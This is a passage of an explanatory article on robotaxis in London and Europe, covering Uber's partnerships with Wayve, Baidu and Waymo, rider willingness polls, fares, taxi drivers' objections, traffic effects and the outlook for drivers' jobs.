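Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told analysts in August that Uber would offer Baidu's cars in London as well as Wayve's. Uber has agreements with more than 25 companies in freight, delivery and robotaxis, including Baidu, Momenta and Pony.ai, according to S&P Global (2026).

When a Londoner requests an UberX, Uber's software will assign the trip to Wayve, Baidu or a human driver. Trips per day have the largest effect on a robotaxi's costs, so these assignments could determine which developer makes money. Uber has reasons to favour Wayve, since it owns part of the company and the cars for Wayve's London service, which cost Uber money when they are empty. But if Baidu accepted a smaller share of the fare, Uber would have a reason to send Baidu's cars instead or ask Wayve for the same terms.

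Waymo has had a similar conflict for some time, since it supplies Uber in Austin and Atlanta and will compete with it in London. Khosrowshahi called Waymo a very important partner and expected the arrangement in those two cities to continue in 2027, but added that Uber didn't want to depend on one partner. Wayve has just as much reason not to depend on Uber. The June memorandum leaves it free to work with other platforms, and Wayve could ask Uber to guarantee a minimum number of trips per car. Neither company appears to have announced such a guarantee.

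Uber likewise plans to split its investment in self-driving vehicles, putting about $10 billion over several years partly into developers' shares and partly into commitments for about 120,000 vehicles. Most of those vehicles are a long way off. In November, Uber announced plans for more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026).

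### Would enough people ride?

Robotaxi rides are unlikely to be cheap at first. Jeremy Bird of Lyft told AFP that fares in London would probably be "pretty similar" to those of traditional taxis, The Star reported. Waymo promised fares in line with the market but noted that it can often charge more, according to Chan.

The companies plan to charge roughly the same as ordinary taxis, but a British poll suggests that equal prices may not attract many riders. In October 2025, YouGov found that 85% of British adults would choose an ordinary taxi over a driverless one if cost and convenience were the same, and that 59% wouldn't feel comfortable in a self-driving taxi under any circumstances, according to Sky News' *Autonomous robo-taxis now driving themselves on British streets* (2026).

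A small service can do well without the other 85%. If 1% of London's nearly 10 million people took a robotaxi once a fortnight, they would make about 7,100 trips a day, enough to keep more than 350 cars busy at 20 trips each. A fleet of several thousand cars would also need customers who are reluctant today.

No newer British poll appears to have repeated YouGov's questions, but other surveys, including the London Assembly's, found similar attitudes. BCG surveyed more than 9,000 consumers and found that 30% to 35% of Americans and Europeans were willing to use robotaxis, compared with about 60% of Chinese consumers. This supports Lahiri's claim that Chinese consumers are more willing. Hagenmaier and colleagues expect the European share to pass 45% by 2030.

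Actual fares are better evidence of what people will pay than polls are, and they vary a lot by city. Uber estimates that robotaxi trips in San Francisco generally cost at least 15% more than an equivalent UberX, and people still take them. In Los Angeles they cost about 20% less, yet each car makes about half as many trips as in San Francisco. Uber competes with those services and has an interest in showing that San Francisco is unusual. Still, its figures suggest that people will pay extra for a driverless car in some places, and that a discount may not fill the cars in others.

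There is little evidence that people change their minds after a ride. Wayve's Kaity Fischer says passengers soon go back to their phones, and Verne's customers in Zagreb rate their rides highly, but these people chose to ride. A proper test would survey the same people, including some who were reluctant, before and after their first ride, but nobody appears to have published one for Europe.

Good public transport also limits demand. The University of St. Gallen's *Promoting the “European approach” to autonomous driving* (2026) predicts that robotaxis will add little in cities that already have many ways to get around, and more in the countryside, where people may have no alternative to a car. One of the report's four authors works for Mobileye, so the caution about cities runs against that author's commercial interest. Kevin Vincent, who directs a centre for automated driving research at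 Coventry University, told Chan that robotaxis might suit villages that have lost their buses.

Private companies are unlikely to start in villages. If a village car made ten trips a day instead of 20, its cost per paid kilometre would nearly double, even before counting the longer empty drives between villages. The St. Gallen researchers suggest that robotaxis in some regions might therefore have to be part of subsidised public transport.

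### The taxi trade's objections

Steve McNamara of London's taxi association calls robotaxis "a solution looking for a problem". He also doubts that they can cope with pedestrians, who may legally cross almost anywhere in Britain. He told Chan that it is nearly impossible to drive in London without someone walking in front of the car.

Frank O'Beirne, who has driven a black cab for 14 years, gave a more specific example. Two blind passengers wanted to go to a Chinese restaurant near Leicester Square. O'Beirne parked, walked them across the road and found the restaurant in the basement of a casino. A driverless car could have taken them to the right street, but they would have had to find the restaurant without the driver's help.

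Waymo's spokesman Ethan Teicher answered that the company is "not here to replace anyone" and is adding another option. Waymo officials also noted that they had 1,000 vehicles in San Francisco, to show that they wouldn't suddenly flood London with cars. Alex Kendall of Wayve described robotaxis as another choice alongside the Tube, cycling and walking.

Those replies are reasonable for the first few years, but not for the business the companies hope to build. Hagenmaier and colleagues project that robotaxis, once fully scaled, will replace 55% to 85% of taxi and ride-hailing trips in economically developed cities. Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* that Khosrowshahi has predicted robots could provide most of Uber's rides in that time.

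The number of black cabs in London fell by a third, from 22,300 in 2009 to 14,800 in 2024, which AFP attributes to the rise of Uber. O'Beirne's kind of work may well survive because some passengers need a human driver, but it is less clear that it could support 14,800 cabs.

### Would robotaxis add traffic?

How much car traffic a robotaxi adds depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. In the worked example, a 6-kilometre ride comes with 6 kilometres of empty driving. If the passenger would have taken the bus, the robotaxi adds 12 kilometres of car traffic, because the bus runs anyway. If the passenger would have driven, it adds 6 kilometres but frees a parking space. If the passenger would have taken an ordinary taxi, which also drives around empty, the difference may be small.

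Low fares make the first case more likely. PwC expects robotaxi prices in Germany to be 37% to 61% below those of ordinary taxis in 2035, and warns that such low fares could draw passengers away from buses and trains and congest the roads. It expects local authorities to control the number of robotaxis through licences. Shared rides like MOIA's would help limit congestion, since two passengers going the same way need only one van.

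Cheap robotaxis could also persuade people to give up their cars. In a city like Washington, anyone who drives less than about 2,000 miles a year already saves money by using ride-hailing instead of owning a car. Driverless taxis could raise that threshold to 7,500 miles, according to McKinsey research reported by All About Industries. Most European cities would welcome fewer parked cars, but former owners would still travel, and robotaxis would add to traffic by driving empty between passengers.

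These are all forecasts. Europe's fleets are far too small to have a measurable effect on traffic.

### What would happen to drivers' jobs?

Uber's evidence from America is encouraging so far. In Austin and Atlanta, where hundreds of robotaxis use its network, the number of human drivers and their average hourly earnings both rose over the year. But Khosrowshahi had said a few months earlier that it was too soon to tell whether robotaxis had caused the growth in those markets. Robotaxis still provided only about 0.1% of ride-hailing trips worldwide, and results from a few hundred cars in growing cities can't show how several thousand would affect drivers' pay.

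The British government expects the self-driving industry to create 38,000 jobs by 2035. That is fewer than Uber's 45,000 licensed drivers in London alone, though many of them will still be driving in 2035. The new jobs will also be different, and a driver can't easily become a software engineer.

PwC estimates that each driverless public transport vehicle would replace one or two drivers and need about half an employee for monitoring, maintenance and other work. If robotaxis were similar, a fleet of 1,000 would replace 1,000 to 2,000 drivers and employ about 500 people.

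How much robotaxis hurt drivers depends on how many people still want the job. Germany's taxi drivers are retiring faster than younger people replace them, so robotaxis there could partly fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant. Khosrowshahi accepts that lawmakers' worries about job losses and congestion are real, and has argued for introducing robotaxis slowly enough to resolve them.
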